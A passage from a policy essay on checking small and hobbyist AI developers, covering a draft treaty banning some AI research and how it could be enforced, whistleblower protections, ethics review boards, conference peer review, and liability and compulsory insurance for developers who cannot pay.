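The researcher in the last row resembles the one who built Mirendil-Base, and would be by far the easiest to supervise. The owner of eight H100s is nearly invisible, and could use the agents for anything from medical research to breaking into other people's computers. The company that published the weights is also this person's supplier, but it could only have refused before releasing them. If large companies stopped publishing capable models, working out of sight would gradually get harder, but so would the work of the students, volunteers and independent testers who rely on the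 same files.

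## Checks on research and on people

Suppliers are unlikely to notice someone who runs open-weight agents on eight H100s at home. Governments could instead restrict the research, reward people who report it, require that it be reviewed in advance, or make the developer pay for any damage.

### A ban on some research

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research as well as chips, partly because steady progress in algorithms would keep forcing the chip limits down. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. A completely different kind of AI might need far less hardware, so the treaty could extend its restrictions to fields such as brain-inspired AI. This makes it one of the few proposals that would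 apply to the small team Byrnes imagines.

The treaty restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, for example across many scattered sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which people could do under monitoring, and "prohibited" research. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching, hosting or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

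The treaty does not exempt small groups. DiLoCo-style training over the internet falls under the second item almost by definition, and Muon might fall under the first. bloc97's formula for longer context windows is harder to classify, because it made existing models more useful without making training cheaper. Each country would have an agency that explains the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and gives them a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but the agency would have to know who those researchers are. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, while people with basic technical knowledge of AI may number in the tens of millions. An agency could keep in touch with the company staff and perhaps the conference attendees.

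### How inspectors would look for it

Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established organisations such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers", who may have ideological motives. If this last group makes any progress, he expects it to come slowly, with many people contributing, or through a new kind of AI.

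His 28 methods of checking or prevention fall into four groups, which differ a lot in how useful they would be against a small group that the authorities have never heard of:

| Target | Number | Examples | Use against an unknown small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Some |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI that reviews code, approval of research plans | None unless the group declares itself |
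| Monitored chips | 5 | Checks on training code and on what people ask models to do | None on the group's own chips |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security at AI companies, limits on releasing weights | Possibly a lot, if the limits come early enough |

So 17 of the 28 require the authorities to already know about the organisation or its chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s. He also warns that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only compute. Agents can already do much of this work, and nobody can recall open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

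The authorities would have two advantages. First, many hobbyists want others to see their work, and Scher suggests monitoring public research much as nuclear inspectors already analyse scientific papers. An official who read Reddit would have found bloc97's formula the day it appeared, but by then everyone else could read it too. Second, a group might want to try its new method on a large cluster, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar technique if they reviewed the training code.

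Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would pull out. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's progress would take ten years at 10% of the effort. But progress might slow by less, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and use AI agents to replace lost colleagues. Hobbyists also don't depend on investors.

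Total effort is an even poorer guide to the risk of a single harmful release. Suppose ninety groups each have a 1% chance of releasing something dangerous, and ten others, which are more reckless, each have a 10% chance. The chance of at least one dangerous release is about 86%. If the ban persuades the ninety to stop but the ten carry on, that chance falls only to about 65%.

### Free inquiry, surveillance and lost benefits

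The treaty's drafters admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. Whether this is constitutional is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI algorithms would probably be harder to defend, because the algorithms have far more peaceful uses and many more people already work on them. Existing export controls wouldn't be enough either, because they generally don't cover software that its makers have published without restrictions, according to a memo on the government's current powers by LawAI, a legal research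 organisation.

Surveillance is most worrying when it targets the people who are hardest to find. An auditor in OpenAI's offices intrudes mainly on people who know the auditor is there. To find an unknown hobbyist, the authorities would have to look through the messages, purchases or electricity use of many people who had done nothing wrong. Scher's list includes sting operations and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse some of his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The drafters propose narrow powers, international control and transparency as safeguards. These seem feasible for inspecting data centres, but less so for searching the private lives of amateurs.

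A ban would also give up benefits, possibly for decades, since the drafters want it to last until researchers have a record of solving safety problems reliably. People could keep using existing AI and building specialised systems, but general methods often come out of specialised work. The Transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so an official might well have approved it as research on an application. A stricter official who rejected it would also have blocked better translation. Whether a ban is worth these losses depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. The drafters think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a ban, which is hard to dispute, but people who put the chance far lower have good reason to object.

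### Informants

Scher considers whistleblowing one of the most useful methods against secret projects, and it intrudes on few innocent people. But whistleblowers can lose a lot of money. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law gave him little protection and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

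The United States has no single federal whistleblowing law, and protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic dangers, but late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect people who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

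None of this does much to check a developer who works alone, because the people most likely to notice a problem are outsiders, such as a friend, a customer or someone on the same forum. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the pending bills for covering only people a company pays, and contrast them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme, which also rewards outsiders.

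The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. That works well against rich companies. An informant can receive up to $30 million from a $100 million penalty, but at most $60,000 if the authorities take all of a hobbyist's $200,000. A government could offer larger rewards from public funds, but people might then report rivals or harmless projects. Developers would also have a reason to stop showing unfinished work to strangers, even though doing so can lead them to reconsider a release. Connor Leahy changed his mind about releasing his copy of GPT-2 because he told people about it first.

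### Ethics boards and funders

University ethics boards mainly protect research participants, and under American rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results. A few institutions have created bodies with a broader remit. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists examples at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and Stanford University.

Researchers at Stanford can't receive money from certain AI grants until they have completed the university's Ethics and Society Review. They must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy reads the statement and can ask for changes. It then makes a recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, in which the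 panel reviewed 41 proposals. The panel asked for further work on all six large proposals and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project.

Some of the changes were real commitments. After the panel asked whether an AI tutor might replace teachers, the team building it promised to design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team, which was developing a way to detect stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published, though employers who want to spy on their staff could ignore the explanation.

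Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Bernstein and colleagues helped create the scheme they evaluated, they didn't measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen the grant because of the review. The study also didn't test whether the finished projects did less harm.

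The scheme works because academics need money early, while they can still change their plans. Larger funders have similar power. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme checked the ethics of every proposal it was considering funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harms.

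These reviews don't cover people who pay for their own projects, or start-ups whose investors ask no such questions. A company that lends chips to researchers for free, as Google did to Leahy, could extend the idea a little further by reasonably asking for a page on what might go wrong, but this wouldn't reach someone using a gaming card at home.

### Conference reviewers

Conferences reach more people than a single university's grant scheme, but usually after the research is finished. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a reviewer raises an ethical concern at ICLR, one of the main AI conferences. They found ethics flags on 2,498 of nearly 48,000 submissions, then traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn but later reappeared in public.

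In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76 papers, or 17%, showed a relevant change in methods or procedures, such as removing details that identified people or adding a safety test. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

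The study could not count projects that authors abandoned because a reviewer flagged them, so ethics review may have more effect than these figures show. Some authors may also have been right to ignore the flag, since usually only one of three to five reviewers raised it. Still, the research went unchanged in 83% of these cases, so ethics review isn't a strong check.

Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags, in confidence, when they resubmit a paper. They also suggest an ethics review before the main submission, while researchers can still change their experiments. Both measures would probably help with academics, but a hobbyist who has already posted the code can skip the conference, and extra requirements would make skipping it more tempting.

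Compulsory review before publication would close this gap in theory. American law allows something similar for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid patent applicants from publishing or even using their inventions. But the government learns of these inventions through the applications. Someone who uploads a file to GitHub or Hugging Face doesn't have to apply, so the review would depend on those sites to enforce it.

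### Developers who can't pay

Liability can check developers without requiring advance approval of their work. People injured by a developer's carelessness can sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying should make the developer more careful. This works only if the developer has enough money to pay.

If a project has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, the expected harm is 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million. A developer who owns $200,000 can pay no more than that, so the developer's expected payment is only 0.001 × $200,000 = $200. A $10,000 safety test that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500,000 but the developer's expected payment by only $100.

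Lawyers call people who can't pay what a court might order "judgment-proof". If a disaster that costs $200,000 would already bankrupt a developer, the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to prevent one that costs $1 billion. Most such developers are less reckless than this suggests, since decent people don't want to hurt others and the prospect of losing everything they own is frightening even when it's unlikely.

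Some small groups have a lot of money. Mirendil has raised $1.2 billion, so it could pay a large claim unless it had already spent the money on chips. Clearview AI, by contrast, was so short of cash that it had to offer the people in its database a share of the company. Nobody can fine or sue a developer whose real name is unknown. Prison can deter a developer with no money, but prosecutors would still have to identify them.

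### Compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes liability rules for frontier AI developers based on those for the nuclear power industry. Developers would be liable for events that cause a catastrophe, or easily could have, even if they had been careful. In return, the law would cap the amount they owe, and victims could sue nobody else. Developers would have to carry insurance for these claims.

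In the example, a policy that covered the full $1 billion would have to cost at least $1 million, the expected loss. If the $10,000 test halved the risk, the insurer could cut the price by $500,000, so the developer would pay for the test. The insurer would also give a second opinion on the risk, and it would lose money if it were too optimistic.

But a developer with $200,000 can't afford a $1 million policy, so compulsory insurance would stop the project, just as the malpractice premiums in Sharma's licensing plan could keep out engineers who work alone. Stopping it might be right if the project is worth less than $1 million to the world. If it's worth $5 million to people who download it for free, the developer can't collect that money to pay the insurer, so the rule would block a project that does more good than harm.

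A lower insurance requirement is affordable but doesn't achieve much. Insurance for the first $10 million of damage would cost about $10,000. The safety test would cut the premium by $5,000, less than the test costs, so the developer would skip it unless the insurer insisted. An insurer that earns $10,000 from a policy can't spend weeks examining the code.

Insurers would also struggle to set premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks differently. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium. If several compete for a customer, the one that most underestimates the danger can offer the lowest price, another example of the winner's curse.

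*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests a compulsory government scheme for risks too large for any insurer, such as human extinction. Officials would survey experts, including the developers, and charge each developer a fee based on the estimated risk. The fees could help pay for safety research. The scheme is practical for a few large companies, but experts couldn't assess every model on Hugging Face, and a flat fee would give small developers no reason to be careful. LawAI recommends larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks, but these have little effect on someone who couldn't pay the ordinary damages.

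Any compulsory insurance scheme needs somebody to check who is covered. A cloud company or model host could ask for proof, but a person who works at home and shares files privately might never have to show it.

### Making suppliers liable

Victims could instead sue the cloud company, the model host or the developer of the original model. These companies can usually pay, and they would have a reason to check their customers.

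The danger is that hosts would check too much or turn small developers away. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one upload in a million leads to $100 million in harm. The average cost is $100 per upload, or $120 million for a site with 1.2 million models. A host earns little or nothing from most free uploads, so it might charge for them, demand insurance or accept files only from companies it knows. A large developer could publish on its own website, but a student would have nowhere to publish. Similarly, a company that had to pay for all the harm strangers did with its open-weight models would probably stop releasing them.

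Under Trout's plan, victims of a catastrophe could sue only the frontier developer. That is simple when the developer is a company with insurance, but the same rule could leave people harmed by an uninsured hobbyist without compensation.

A narrower rule would make suppliers pay only if they ignored a specific warning or skipped a cheap and obvious check. A host might be liable if it kept a deepfake model of a private person online after she complained, while the maker of the chip that trained it would owe her nothing. This would give hosts a reason to enforce rules many already have. It would do less about a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the tests that might reveal the danger are neither cheap nor obvious.
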